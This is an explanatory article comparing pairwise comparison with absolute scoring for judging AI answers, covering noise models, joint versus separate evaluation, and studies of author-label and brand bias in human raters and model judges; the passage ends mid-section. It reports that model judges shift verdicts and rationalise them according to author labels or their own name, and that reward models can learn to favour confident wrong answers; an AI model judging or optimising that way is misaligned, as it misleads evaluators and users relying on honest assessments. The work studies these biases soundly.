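# Source-blind pairwise comparison versus absolute scoring of model outputs

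## What raters are asked and what they are told

Pairwise comparison and absolute scoring are the two usual ways to collect judgments about AI systems' answers. In a pairwise comparison, the judge reads two answers to the same prompt and says which is better. Some versions allow a tie, and those that don't are called forced choice. In absolute scoring, the judge reads one answer and gives it a number on a fixed scale, often 1 to 7. The judge may be a person (a rater) or an AI model that stands in for one (a model judge).

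Whoever designs the evaluation also decides what to tell raters about authorship. A judgment is source-blind if nobody tells the rater which model, company or person wrote the answer. Otherwise the rater sees a source label, which may be true or, in an experiment, false. Both pairwise comparison and absolute scoring can be done with or without source labels.

| | Score one item | Choose between two |
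|---|---|---|
| Source shown | A critic gives four stars to a novel with the author's name on the cover | A shopper picks one of two branded coffees |
| Source hidden | An examiner marks a script that carries only a candidate number | A taster says which of two unmarked glasses holds the better wine |

Leaderboards rank systems using such judgments, either by average score or by win rate, the share of its comparisons that a system wins. Developers also use the judgments to train chatbots. They fit a reward model, which takes a prompt and an answer and outputs a single number, to predict the judgments. They then train the chatbot to give answers that the reward model scores highly. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2025) points out that language models now stand in for human labellers in both ranking and training.

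Reward models are trained differently on ratings and comparisons. In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) rescaled ratings from 1–7 to 0–1 and trained one reward model to predict them. They trained another on comparisons to give the preferred answer a higher reward than the rejected one, leaving out pairs the judge had called equal because these have no winner to learn from. With each reward model, they then had the chatbot write several answers and kept the one with the highest reward. A reward model trained either way can learn to reward anything that swayed the judges, such as a confident tone, along with the answer's merit.

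### A model of one judgment

A simple sum is enough to see what each design choice does:

perceived value = detected quality + style + source label + rater leniency + noise

Detected quality is the merit that the judge notices, which may differ from the answer's actual merit if, for example, the judge misses a false claim. Style is whatever tone, fluency and layout add to the rating. An answer has a style advantage when it gains from these although its content is no better. Length bias, which favours longer answers beyond what the extra content is worth, can be included in the same term. The source label raises or lowers the rating according to what the judge thinks of the named author. Leniency is a rater's general generosity. *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment* (Song, Riley et al., 2025) lists it among the influences on human annotation that are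 difficult to control. Noise is what would change if the same rater judged the same answer on another day.

An absolute score is this sum rounded to the nearest point on the scale, so it includes every term. A pairwise comparison shows only which of two sums is larger, so the rater's leniency cancels because it is in both. The effect of a label that both answers share cancels too. A rater who takes half a point off everything marked "AI" will give lower scores but make the same choices.

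But pairwise comparison introduces position bias, which favors the answer shown on the left or shown first. Model judges have this bias, and the usual precaution is to ask them twice, swapping the order of the answers. Bansal and colleagues did this for each pair and recorded a tie if the judge's preference flipped.

Blinding removes the effect of the source label, provided the judge does not guess the source. Style can reveal the source, and a guess, right or wrong, can influence the judge as a label would. The effect of style itself remains under blinding, in both pairwise comparison and absolute scoring.

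The comparison half of this model is almost a century old. In 1927 the psychologist Louis Thurstone, in *A Law of Comparative Judgment*, worked out the arithmetic of choosing between handwriting samples, children's drawings or lifted weights. The same specimen strikes the same observer as better on one occasion than on another, and Thurstone spaced the scale so that these impressions follow a normal (bell-shaped) curve. How far apart two specimens lie then follows from how often one beats the other. In the simplest version, called Case V, all specimens have impressions of equal spread, and

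distance between two specimens = 1.4142 × *x*

where the unit of distance is that common spread and *x* is the point on the standard normal curve that corresponds to the observed share of wins. The factor is the square root of two. It appears because a choice combines the noise of two impressions.

Thurstone also saw that the two impressions might not vary independently. An observer in a generous mood overrates both specimens, but this is leniency again and cancels out in the difference between them. Contrast pushes the impressions apart, because an unusually fine specimen makes the one beside it look a little worse. Thurstone thought this effect was slight for complicated things like handwriting and assumed it was zero. That assumption is less safe for AI answers, for reasons given below.

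### A hesitant right answer and a confident wrong one

Suppose a rater detects quality worth 4.0 in a correct answer and 3.6 in a wrong one, having partly noticed that something is wrong with it. The correct answer's hesitant tone adds 0.1 and the wrong answer's confident tone adds 0.8, so the perceived values before noise are 4.1 and 4.4. Both round to 4, so without noise the rater would give the two answers the same score.

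Suppose a rater must choose between the two answers, and each score has normal noise with a standard deviation of 0.5. The difference between the scores then has a standard deviation of 0.5 × 1.4142, or 0.71. The gap of 0.3 is 0.42 standard deviations, so the rater picks the wrong answer about 66% of the time. If the first answer also gets a position bonus of 0.2, this rises to 76% when the wrong answer comes first and falls to 56% when it comes second. Averaging over both orders gives 66% again, so swapping the order corrects for position bias but not for the bias towards tone.

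But reading two answers together may also change what the rater notices. If the answers contradict each other, the rater may go back to check and find the error. Suppose this lowers the wrong answer's detected quality from 3.6 to 2.1, which takes its perceived value down to 2.9. The correct answer now leads by 1.2 and wins about 95% of the time, although the wrong answer sounds as confident as before. Any drop larger than 0.3 would make the correct answer more likely to win.

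Scoring on a coarse scale mostly does not protect against style, even though both answers scored 4. With noise of 0.5, a scorer gives 5 or more to the hesitant answer 21% of the time and to the confident one 42% of the time. The averages over many scores are 4.10 and 4.40, which restores the whole gap. Rounding hides the gap only when the scorer is close to noiseless.

| Standard deviation of noise | Average score, hesitant and correct | Average score, confident and wrong | Gap |
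|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 4.00 | 4.02 | 0.02 |
| 0.1 | 4.00 | 4.16 | 0.16 |
| 0.2 | 4.02 | 4.31 | 0.29 |
| 0.5 | 4.10 | 4.40 | 0.30 |

Differences in leniency can have the same effect as noise. A rater who is 0.2 more generous perceives 4.3 and 4.6 and reports a 4 and a 5. Scoring also doesn't need a much larger sample to reveal the bias. At a noise of 0.5, about 30 scores for each answer separate the averages by two standard errors, and about 33 forced choices separate the win rate from 50% by the same margin.

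The nearly noiseless row is more realistic for model judges than for human raters, because a model can return almost the same score each time. Tripathi and colleagues gave model judges pairs of answers that matched in quality but differed in style. Under absolute scoring, the judges gave identical scores to more than four fifths of the pairs, but they seldom declared a tie when comparing the answers directly. A judge unaffected by style would give identical scores, but so would a judge with a small, consistent bias toward one style if its scores were rounded, so the tie rate alone cannot show whether style affected the judges.

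### From many choices to one strength per system

A leaderboard may have dozens of systems, and some pairs of them will rarely or never meet. The Bradley–Terry model fills the gaps. It assigns each system one positive number, its strength, and states that

chance that A beats B = strength of A / (strength of A + strength of B)

If A has strength 6, B strength 3 and C strength 1, then A beats B in 6 of 9 comparisons (67%), B beats C in 3 of 4 (75%), and A beats C in 6 of 7 (86%). The odds multiply, so A's 2 to 1 odds against B and B's 3 to 1 odds against C give A 6 to 1 odds against C. This makes it possible to predict how A would do against C even if the two were never compared directly. Strengths of 60, 30 and 10 would give the same predictions because only the ratios matter.

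*The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) traces the Bradley-Terry formula to Ernst Zermelo's 1928 work on chess. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it in 1952. Under the formula, the log-odds that one item beats another equal the difference between their log-strengths. Thurstone's model has the same structure but uses the normal curve instead of the logistic one, and Hamilton and colleagues note that the two usually give very similar fits in practice. Bansal and colleagues' comparison-trained reward model also uses the Bradley-Terry formula, with an answer's reward as its log-strength.

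The model gives each system a single number, so it cannot represent a lasting cycle in which A tends to beat B, B tends to beat C and C tends to beat A. A system that has never lost has no finite strength, since a larger number always fits its record a little better. Strengths also summarise who won but not why. The 66% in the example above is odds of about 2 to 1, so a system that always wrote confident wrong answers of that kind would get about twice the strength of one that wrote the hesitant correct ones. Some leaderboards add terms for length and layout to the formula for this reason.

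### Does comparing make people more accurate?

The case for comparison rests largely on the belief that people compare more reliably than they score. *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* (Shah, Parekh and colleagues, 2014) tested this belief in seven experiments on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each experiment randomly assigned 100 participants to one of two versions. One version asked for a number for each item, and the other showed the same items in pairs and asked which had the larger number. The researchers converted the numbers into orderings so that they could count errors in both versions, and they counted a tie between two numbers as half an error.

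Comparison had the lower error rate in all seven tasks. The margin was wide for distances between cities (17% against 46%) and areas of circles (6% against 18%), but narrow for the quality of advertising taglines (29% against 31%). Comparison was also faster. The median participant took 144 seconds to compare paragraphs by their number of spelling mistakes and 525 seconds to count the mistakes. Taglines and the relevance of search results had no true answer, so "error" for those tasks means disagreement among participants. Judging a chatbot's prose is often more like those two tasks than like estimating the area of a circle.

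But a comparison provides less information than a score. It yields a single bit (this one or that one), while a score can take many values. Shah and colleagues proved that, for a given number of items, the error of both methods shrinks in proportion to the number of judgments, so comparison is more accurate whenever its noise is low enough. Their upper and lower bounds for comparison differ by a factor of more than 400,000, so the theorem shows which method is better only when one is much noisier than the other. They recommend trying both methods on a few items with known answers and measuring the noise.

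However, none of the seven tasks paired a persuasive wrong item with an unpersuasive right one. Lower noise makes raters more consistent, but it favors whichever answer has the higher perceived value, even if that answer is wrong. In the worked example, halving the noise to 0.25 raises the confident wrong answer's share of forced choices from 66% to 80%.

The experiments count against the assumption that people compare two items by scoring each in their heads and subtracting. If they did, asking for the scores and doing the subtraction for them should lose nothing, but it lost a good deal. Shah and colleagues infer that comparing is a different mental process from scoring. This leaves open whether the factors that add up to a rater's judgment of one answer stay the same when the rater also sees a second.

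### Joint and separate evaluation

Psychologists had studied that question with consumer goods. Hsee (1996), in *The Evaluability Hypothesis*, asked 116 students to imagine they were music majors with between $10 and $50 to spend on a used music dictionary. One dictionary had 10,000 entries and was like new. The other had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. Students who saw only one dictionary offered on average $24 for the like-new one and $20 for the torn one. Students who saw both offered $19 for the like-new one and $27 for the torn one.

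Hsee calls judging one item alone separate evaluation and judging two side by side joint evaluation. The explanation is that some attributes are harder than others to judge without a comparison. Students can easily tell that a torn cover is bad, but few know whether 10,000 entries is many or few for a music dictionary. The number therefore hardly affects the price they offer until they can compare it with another dictionary's.

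The overall reversal was statistically strong, but the evidence for its separate-evaluation half was weak on its own (a *p*-value of about 0.1). Related experiments support that half. In Hsee (1998), people who each saw only one dinner set valued 24 intact pieces more highly than a set with the same 24, seven more intact pieces and a few broken ones. *Interpreting studies where the main finding replicates but not the control condition*, a 2025 SIPS conference talk, reported a replication of the 1998 work with 403 participants. The odd preferences in separate evaluation reappeared in every study, and the supposedly obvious joint preferences had weaker support.

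Seeing a second answer can make an attribute easier to judge, but so can background information. In his 1996 paper, Hsee also asked students to price two CD players, one with less sound distortion and one that held more discs. *Preference Reversals Between Joint and Separate Evaluations of Options* (Hsee, Loewenstein and colleagues, 1999) reports the averages. Students who knew nothing about distortion figures offered $212 for the better-sounding player and $256 for the larger-capacity one when they saw only one player, and $228 and $204 when they saw both. Students who were first told the best and worst distortion figures on the market offered more for the better-sounding player in either case, by $222 to $177 when they saw only one and $222 to $186 when they saw both. By the same logic, a rater who scores single answers with a reference answer or a good marking guide might catch the errors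 that a comparison would expose.

Hsee's two arrangements do not exactly match absolute scoring and pairwise comparison, because the students above all named a price, whether they saw one item or two. Moving from scores to forced choices changes both what judges see and what they report, so either change could cause a difference between the formats. Evaluation is also seldom fully separate, and Hsee and colleagues treat the distinction as a continuum, because someone who judges items one after another remembers the earlier ones. A rater on the fortieth answer of the day, for example, can compare it with the previous thirty-nine.

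The theory's prediction for confident answers depends on which attribute is hard to judge alone. That attribute may be correctness. A fluent paragraph about drug interactions sounds fine to a reader who does not know the subject, and the reader notices its confidence at once, like the clean cover of the smaller dictionary. A second answer that contradicts it gives the reader a reason to doubt it and something to check. If so, comparison leads raters to give correctness more weight, and the worked example moves towards its 95%.

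The other candidate is tone. Readers may not know how assertive a normal answer is, and may not notice slightly firmer wording until they see a hedged version next to it. If they cannot verify either answer, the contradiction between the two doesn't show them which is wrong, and the comparison only makes the difference in tone clearer. Tripathi and colleagues argue along these lines that relative judgments amplify subtle and often unimportant differences such as tone. In the worked example, if the error stays hidden and the contrast doubles the difference in style from 0.7 to 1.4, the wrong answer wins 92% of the time.

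Some experiments have found exaggeration of this sort, though not with AI answers. Anvari and colleagues (2021), in *Misprediction of affective outcomes due to different evaluation modes*, repeated two experiments by Hsee and Jiao Zhang. In the first, people who saw several outcomes side by side, such as selling 80, 160 or 240 copies of a book, overestimated how much the difference in numbers would affect their happiness, but they did not overestimate the effect of differences in kind. FORRT's register of replications lists the overall result as mixed in its entry *Distinction Bias*. Answers of different lengths differ in number, while a true answer differs from a false one in kind. It is unclear which sort of difference a confident tone makes.

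## Literary passages and poems with true, false and missing author labels

The source label is the easiest part of a judgment to test, because an experimenter can change it without changing the text. Haverals and Martin (2026) did this in *The Human-Authorship Halo*, using Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style* (1947). The book tells one trivial story in 99 styles, in which a passenger boards a bus, argues with another passenger and later gets fashion advice from a friend. They took 30 of these versions from Barbara Wright's English translation, including a sonnet, a version in Cockney and one that avoids the letter "e". They then had GPT-4, a leading AI model when they began in 2024, rewrite the plainest version in each of the same styles.

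The judges were 556 people and 13 AI models. For each choice, they read a passage by Queneau and one by GPT-4 in the same style and picked the one that matched the style better, with no ties allowed. Each person made five choices and saw only one kind of labelling. One group saw the passages labelled only "A" and "B". A second saw true labels, which credited one passage to Queneau and his translator and the other to GPT-4. The third saw those labels swapped.

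| Labels | People who chose GPT-4's passage | Models that chose GPT-4's passage |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.3% | 49.4% |
| True | 47.8% | 29.8% |
| Swapped | 61.5% | 64.1% |
| Swapped minus true | 13.7 points | 34.3 points |

Without labels, people slightly preferred GPT-4's passages and the models split evenly. With true labels, people split about evenly, while the models chose GPT-4's passage less than a third of the time. People also decided faster with labels, in about 90 seconds instead of 116, perhaps because the labels saved them some close reading.

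### What swapping the labels isolates

If every label is true, we cannot tell whether a reader who picks the passage marked "Queneau" is responding to the name or to the writing. Comparing that reader with one who saw no labels helps, but nobody mentioned AI to the second reader. Mentioning AI alone might make people more careful, or more suspicious of both passages.

Readers in the true and swapped groups saw the same passages, the same two labels and the same mention of AI. The groups differed only in which label went with which passage. Suppose GPT-4's passage has an advantage *q* in everything except the label, and a human label is worth *L* more than an AI label. Then

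lead of GPT-4's passage with true labels = *q* − *L*

lead of GPT-4's passage with swapped labels = *q* + *L*

Subtracting the first from the second removes *q*, the difference between the texts, and leaves 2*L*. The 13.7 points therefore include the label's effect twice, once against GPT-4's passage and once in its favour. Compared with the unlabelled group, GPT-4's passages lost 7.5 points under true labels and gained 6.2 under swapped ones.

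Averaging the two lines instead removes *L*, which gives a check on the whole model. If a label adds a fixed amount to perceived value, the midpoint between the labelled groups should match the unlabelled group. On Thurstone's normal curve, people's 47.8% and 61.5% correspond to −0.06 and 0.29. The midpoint of 0.12 corresponds to 54.7%, very close to the 55.3% for readers who saw no labels. For the models, the same calculation predicts 46.6%, at the edge of the margin of error around the observed 49.4%. By Thurstone's formula, the human label adds about 0.25 standard deviations of a single impression to perceived value for people and 0.63 for the models.

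### Model judges and the wording of the label

All 13 models favoured the human label, and all showed a larger effect than the people did. The effect was smallest in Llama 4 Maverick and largest in GPT-3.5 Turbo. The models all date from 2025 or earlier, so later ones may behave differently.

The original labels were not neutral, since one named a celebrated author and the other a software product, so Haverals and Martin repeated the test on the models with the labels "Human-authored" and "AI-authored". The models chose GPT-4's passage 49.7% of the time without labels, 39.6% with true labels and 62.7% with swapped labels. The label effect, meaning the difference between the true and swapped conditions, was 23.1 points. It was still 19.6 points in another repeat that used the labels "an award-winning AI" and "a human".

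Haverals and Martin conclude that the bias depends on the category of author and not on particular wording. That is mostly right, but the effect fell by a third when they removed the names, so the names probably explain part of the original 34.3 points. They ran these repeats only on models. If the names matter as much to people, the 13.7-point effect in people would shrink to about 9 points.

A second study tested whether the result depended on GPT-4's writing. Fourteen models each wrote passages in all 30 styles, and each then judged every model's passages against Queneau's, making 17,596 choices in total. They chose the AI passage 54.5% of the time without labels, 39.9% with true labels and 65.7% with swapped labels, a difference of 25.8 points between true and swapped labels. This effect stayed between 23.6 and 27.1 points when any one model was left out, as judge or as writer. For single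 combinations of judge and writer, it ranged from −6.7 to +70 points, but each combination covers only 30 styles, so −6.7 points is a difference of two choices.

In the second study, each model judged the same pair under both labellings, and the verdict flipped in 32.5% of pairs. The net effect was 25.8 points, so about 29% of pairs must have flipped towards the human label and about 3% away from it.

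The models' explanations also changed with the label. Claude Sonnet 4 praised Queneau's invented science-fiction words, such as "astrohelicoptering", when the label named him, and found them excessive when the label named GPT-4. Haverals and Martin had three other models classify the explanations by type of argument. When a judge argued from vocabulary under both labellings, it used the argument to support opposite passages 31% of the time. The rate was 30% for arguments about formal rules and 9% for arguments about clarity. The judges wrote these explanations after choosing, so the explanations may be justifications rather than causes.

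The figure for formal rules is the most worrying, because anyone can check whether a text follows a rule. GPT-4's attempt to avoid the letter "e" uses it nine times. The models still chose that text 29% of the time under true labels and 64% under swapped labels, which presented it as human writing. People chose it 39% of the time under true labels and 18% under swapped ones. Only about 30 people judged that pair in each group, so the drop may be due to chance, but there is no sign that a human label made them forgive the error.

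It is still unclear why models favor human authors so strongly. Haverals and Martin suspect that training on human preferences teaches models to defer to people, and that "AI" often appears next to criticism in the models' training text. Their experiments do not test either idea.

### Everyday writing

Labels sometimes sway people as much as they sway models, or more. Zhu, Weissburg and colleagues (2024), in *Human Bias in the Face of AI*, had earlier used the same three conditions with Amazon Mechanical Turk workers and more ordinary kinds of text. The workers chose between human and AI versions of rewritten encyclopedia paragraphs, news summaries and persuasive arguments. The AI versions came from ChatGPT, Claude and Llama, and the study collected 16,200 judgments.

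| Task | Chose human text, no labels | True labels | Swapped labels | Label effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewriting | 48.8% | 64.8% | 31.6% | 33.2 points |
| Summaries | 45.0% | 60.8% | 23.5% | 37.3 points |
| Persuasion | 48.9% | 63.7% | 31.6% | 32.1 points |

These effects are more than twice the 13.7 points that Haverals and Martin found in people and about as large as the 34.3 points they found in models. The two studies differ in their texts, labels, questions and participants, so it is hard to say why their results differ. Workers paid around 50 cents a task may have read less closely and relied more on the label. The finding that models are two and a half times as biased as people comes from one experiment and should not be taken as a general ratio.

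The effect of author labels on model judges seems to depend a good deal on the kind of text. In tests reported in *The Silent Judge* (2025), models chose between two texts, one labeled as human-written and the other as AI-written. With stories, GPT-4o chose the first text 78% of the time when it had the human label and 62% when it had the AI label. Gemini 2.5 Flash's rate fell from 83% to 61%. With another set of responses, swapping the labels changed GPT-4o's rate by only 4 points and Gemini's by 6. Both models also showed position bias with stories, usually choosing the first one even when it had the AI label.

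Zhu and colleagues worry that the bias could distort the human feedback used to train chatbots. This could happen when raters compare human-written answers with AI ones and see labels on them. But much of this feedback comes from comparing two AI answers, where the effect of a shared label cancels out.

### Labels on a rating scale

Other researchers have asked for scores instead of choices. In 2024, Brian Porter and Edouard Machery published an experiment in which 696 people rated ten poems. Human poets, from Chaucer to Dorothea Lasky, wrote five of them, and ChatGPT 3.5 wrote the other five in the styles of five other poets. One group was told that a named poet had written each poem, a second was told that "an AI program" had written each one, and a third was told nothing about the author. Half the labels in each of the first two groups were therefore false.

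In *Beauty Is Human*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) reanalysed the data. People who were told that poets wrote the poems rated them 0.81 points higher for quality, on a seven-point scale, than people who were told that an AI program wrote them. As in the first Queneau experiment, the human label also included a writer's name, so respect for famous poets may explain some of the difference.

People who were not told who wrote the poems gave the AI poems an average rating of 5.30 and the human poems 4.18, so the label was not the only influence on ratings.

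Results for relationship advice are similar, but the label effect is smaller. In *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems*, Festor, Snels and Kleinberg (2026) asked people to rate, on five-point scales, advice to a friend facing a breakup. They used the 50 human-written texts and the 50 GPT-4 texts that earlier readers had found most human-sounding. Each participant saw five texts, all under the same label.

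In the first experiment, with 641 people, GPT-4's advice scored 4.02 for overall quality and human advice scored 3.58. Even when labelled as AI, GPT-4's advice scored 3.91, compared with 3.64 for human advice labelled as human. The labels had no significant effect. However, 288 of the 931 original participants could not recall what they had been told about the author. Festor and colleagues excluded them, but their failure to recall it suggests that the labels were easy to overlook.

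A second experiment, with 500 people, repeated the label on every page next to an icon of a person or a robot. This time the human label raised the overall quality rating from 3.60 to 3.91. GPT-4's advice still scored higher than human advice, 4.05 to 3.46, so the label's effect was about half as large as the difference between the texts.

The human label also raised the emotional empathy rating from 3.08 to 3.41. This is weaker evidence of bias, because the rating measured whether the author seemed to have had similar emotions or experiences, and a reader can reasonably doubt that a computer program has had them without thinking less of its advice. The effect on overall quality is harder to justify this way.

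People rate creative writing lower when they believe that an AI model wrote it or helped to write it. *The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty* reports this effect across 16 preregistered experiments with 27,491 people, and it persisted despite several attempts to reduce it.

Labels also affect model judges when they score single texts. In Germani and Spitale (2025), *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, four models scored how much they agreed with statements on social, political and health topics. All four agreed less when the prompt attributed the statement to a Chinese person, especially DeepSeek Reasoner, a Chinese model.

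### Why points and percentages don't convert

An effect of 0.81 points on a scale can't be compared directly with an effect of 13.7 percentage points of choices, because a shift in choices depends on how much the label changes scores, how noisy the judgments are and how far apart the texts were to begin with. The table below holds the label's effect on scores constant. In every row, a text scores 0.3 scale points higher with the human label than with the AI label.

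| Standard deviation of noise | AI text's lead before labels | AI text chosen, true labels | AI text chosen, swapped labels | Label effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0 | 20% | 80% | 60 points |
| 0.5 | 0 | 34% | 66% | 33 points |
| 1.0 | 0 | 42% | 58% | 17 points |
| 0.5 | 1 | 84% | 97% | 13 points |
| 0.5 | 2 | 99.2% | 99.9% | Less than 1 point |

The same bias can thus shift the choices by 60 points or by almost none. This also makes it harder to compare people with models. The 556 people probably varied more in taste than the 13 models did, and disagreement among judges acts like noise when their choices are pooled. The label's larger effect on the models could therefore be partly due to their greater uniformity, even if people and models were equally biased.

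Converting a difference in ratings into a choice rate requires an estimate of the noise, and the overall spread of the ratings overestimates it. In the first advice experiment, differences between raters made up about 29% of the variation in quality ratings, and differences between texts another 19%. Neither would be noise when one rater chooses between two equally good texts. If the second experiment's ratings vary in the same way, its 0.31-point label effect would make raters choose the human-labelled text about 60% of the time, compared with 57% if the overall spread is used. Both figures assume that people score each text and choose the one with the higher score, which the experiments by Shah and colleagues give reason to doubt.

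A better comparison of the formats would have one group score a set of labelled texts and another group choose between the same texts. No published experiment appears to have done this. The closest is Horton, White and Iyengar (2023), *Bias against AI art can enhance perceptions of human creativity*, which used pictures and always asked for ratings, but varied whether people saw both labels.

In the first of these experiments, 119 people rated 28 images, half with AI labels and half with human ones, assigned at random. The AI label lowered all eight ratings, from how expensive the image looked (by 0.45 points) to how bright it was (by 0.08). In the second experiment, 415 people each saw either AI labels on every image, no labels, or a notice that some unspecified images were by AI. AI labels again made the images seem less expensive and less skilful than unlabelled ones, but the effects on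 colour and complexity were no longer significant. Horton and colleagues suggest that seeing both labels in succession strengthened the bias in the first experiment. However, the two experiments are not directly comparable, because the second had no group with human labels.

Two later experiments dealt with this by labelling every painting. Participants rated two paintings in turn, and the second was always the same image. When the second was labelled as human-made, they rated it higher if the first was labelled as AI-made than if both were labelled as human-made. The first experiment, with 405 people, found this increase in aesthetic ratings, and the second experiment, with 789, found it in creativity ratings.

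This is the contrast effect that Thurstone set to zero. A label on one item changed how people rated the item next to it, so adding up separate label effects may underestimate their combined effect when people compare a human-labelled text with an AI-labelled one. If the same is true of text, choosing between differently labelled answers would be more biased than scoring each alone.

### Readers who guess the author

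Readers still wonder who wrote a text when the labels are removed. In the poetry experiment, the 230 people who saw no author label had at least a reason to wonder, because the consent page said the study was about perceptions of authorship. After rating each poem, they said whether a human or an AI had written it. They were right 47.3% of the time, slightly below chance, and judged 61% of the AI poems and 55% of the human poems to be human-written.

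Readers' guesses about authorship were mostly useless, but they were associated with large differences in ratings. Chen and colleagues found that readers rated poems they thought were written by humans 0.89 points higher than poems they thought were written by AI, after adjusting for differences between readers and between poems. The actual labels had a similar effect of 0.81 points.

The guess may have acted as a label and influenced the rating, but being moved by a poem may also have led readers to conclude that a person wrote it. In a related poetry study, when people explained their guesses by citing beauty, emotion or meaning, they had guessed "human" 90% of the time. Something else about a poem, such as a sense of intention, might also raise its rating and make a "human" guess more likely, or readers may want their rating and guess to agree.

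Chen and colleagues found the same link in an online test in which 11,123 people judged whether each of 50 pictures was by a human or an AI. People were 22.1 percentage points more likely to judge their favourite picture human-made than expected from their other verdicts and other people's verdicts on that picture. The link was strongest among people who most disliked AI art, which is expected if beliefs about the author affect liking. But it was still 16.6 points among those who liked AI art most. They have less reason to mark a picture down for being AI-made, so this result fits better with people inferring a human author from their own enjoyment.

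Suppose the worst for blinding, that the guess caused the whole 0.89-point gap. The effect on the contest between human and AI work would still depend on how accurate the guesses were. With equal numbers of human and AI texts,

advantage to human work = value of being taken for human × (2 × accuracy − 1)

If guesses about authorship were 47.3% accurate, the human poems would lose about 0.05 points, far less than the AI poems' lead of 1.12. At 80% accuracy, the human poems would gain 0.53. Unlike random guesses, which add noise to the ratings of both kinds of work, accurate guesses bring back the bias that blinding was supposed to remove.

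How well people can guess which text a human wrote varies with the material. Workers in Zhu and colleagues' study were right about half the time for rewritten paragraphs and persuasive arguments, and 57% of the time for summaries. But even without labels, their guesses about authorship tended to be linked to their preferences. The researchers had asked them to guess before choosing the better text, which may have strengthened the link.

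Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024), in *Attributions toward Artificial Agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, asked the questions in the opposite order. Nearly 300 US adults read ten pairs of short passages about why an act was or was not wrong. In each pair, a university student had written one passage and GPT-4 the other. Participants compared the passages on qualities such as virtue, intelligence and trustworthiness, without being told that a computer had written any of them, and preferred GPT-4's on almost every quality. The researchers then revealed that a computer had written one passage in each pair and asked which one. Participants identified it more often than they would have by chance.

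So the texts contained clues to their source, but GPT-4 still won. Professionals who compare unlabelled human and machine work in their own field may spot such clues more easily. Aharoni and colleagues asked judges to guess the source at the end, which measures how well they can identify it without drawing their attention to it beforehand. This method cannot show whether judges had already guessed the source while judging, since some may have noticed the clues only once they knew to look for them.

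## Model names shown to and hidden from judges

Showing names such as "ChatGPT" and "Claude" can bias a judge's comparison of two AI answers, whereas labelling both "AI" affects them equally. The reputation of a model or company can sway the judge, which is brand bias. A model judge may also favour answers that carry its own name, which is one form of self-preference.

Saraf, Rezvani Boroujeni and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations*, tested how model names affect judgments by ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4. Each model wrote a blog post of about 200 words for each of ten titles. The same models then judged all 30 posts with no labels, with true labels and with two sets of false labels. The first false set labeled ChatGPT's posts as Gemini's, Gemini's as Claude's and Claude's as ChatGPT's, and the second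 rotated the names the other way. The judges picked the best of the three posts on each title and scored posts from 0 to 10 for coherence, informativeness and conciseness.

Across the three labelled conditions, each model's posts appear once under each name, so averaging a name's results over the conditions removes differences in the writing and leaves the effect of the name. Judges choose among three posts, so a name with no effect would be chosen 33% of the time on average. Every judge, including Gemini, chose posts labelled Gemini much less often than that.

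| Judge | Chose Gemini's posts, named "Gemini" | Chose ChatGPT's posts, named "Gemini" | Chose Claude's posts, named "Gemini" | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 1% | 26% | About 21% | 16% |
| Gemini | 11% | 19% | 19% | 16% |
| Claude | 0% | 21% | 18% | 13% |

Without labels, the judges chose Claude's posts between 42% and 47% of the time, so the wrong name cut those posts' wins by more than half. Posts labeled Claude won an average of between 47% and 57% of the time, depending on the judge. The range is partly due to two sentences in the paper that contradict each other about which post Claude chose 54% of the time under the first set of false labels.

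The results without labels contain a more important inconsistency. Saraf and colleagues write that all three judges mildly preferred their own posts, and they give Gemini's figure as 45.3%, but elsewhere they give it as 12.0%. The lower figure must be right, because Gemini chose Claude's posts about 42.7% of the time, which leaves 45.3% for ChatGPT's. Gemini showed no preference for its own writing, whether or not the posts were labelled.

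The percentages are also not all multiples of ten, as they would be if each judge had chosen once for each of the ten titles, so each judge must have chosen many times among the same three posts. Repeating the choices averages out the randomness in a model's replies, but another ten titles might still have given noticeably different figures.

### Are choices more open to brand bias than scores?

Changing the model names shifted choices by up to 50 percentage points and scores by up to 12 points out of 100. Saraf and colleagues infer that picking a winner is more open to bias than scoring specific qualities. But, as with the human and AI labels, shifts in choices and shifts in scores are not directly comparable, and the same bias can produce both figures.

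Suppose three posts each deserve 8 out of 10. The name Claude raises a post's perceived value by 0.6 points, the name Gemini lowers it by 0.6, and the name ChatGPT doesn't change it. Each judgment has normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1 point.

| Name on the post | Average score out of 10 | Share of choices won |
|---|---|---|
| Claude | 8.6 | 59% |
| ChatGPT | 8.0 | 29% |
| Gemini | 7.4 | 12% |

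Renaming a post from "Gemini" to "Claude" raises its score by 1.2 points, equivalent to 12 points on a 100-point scale, and raises its share of choices by 47 percentage points. These increases almost exactly match the study's two largest shifts, although in this example the name affects perceived value equally in both formats.

The example depends on the posts being about equally good, which was probably true of many of the real ones. One of the researchers read all 30 and found them hard to rank.

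Choices could still be more biased than scores. The judges scored three named qualities but chose on overall merit, and a name may affect an overall impression more than it affects a score for conciseness, which hardly changed. Such a difference would come from what the judges were asked as much as from the format. A fairer test would count how often new names changed which post in each group of three had the highest total score, and compare this with how often they changed the judge's direct choice. Saraf and colleagues collected both kinds of judgment but did not make this comparison.

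### "Your own" and "another language model"

When Claude favours a post labelled "Claude", it may do so because the name has a good reputation or because the name is its own. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, separated these causes by leaving out names and telling ten model judges that a piece of work was either "your own selection" or the work of "another language model".

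They also removed writing style as a factor. Each model made 30 selections of 20 items from a shared list of 200 one-sentence story requirements, such as an event or a character. The judges scored each selection from 1 to 7 on originality, coherence and two other qualities. Because every model chose from the same sentences, no judge could favour its own phrasing.

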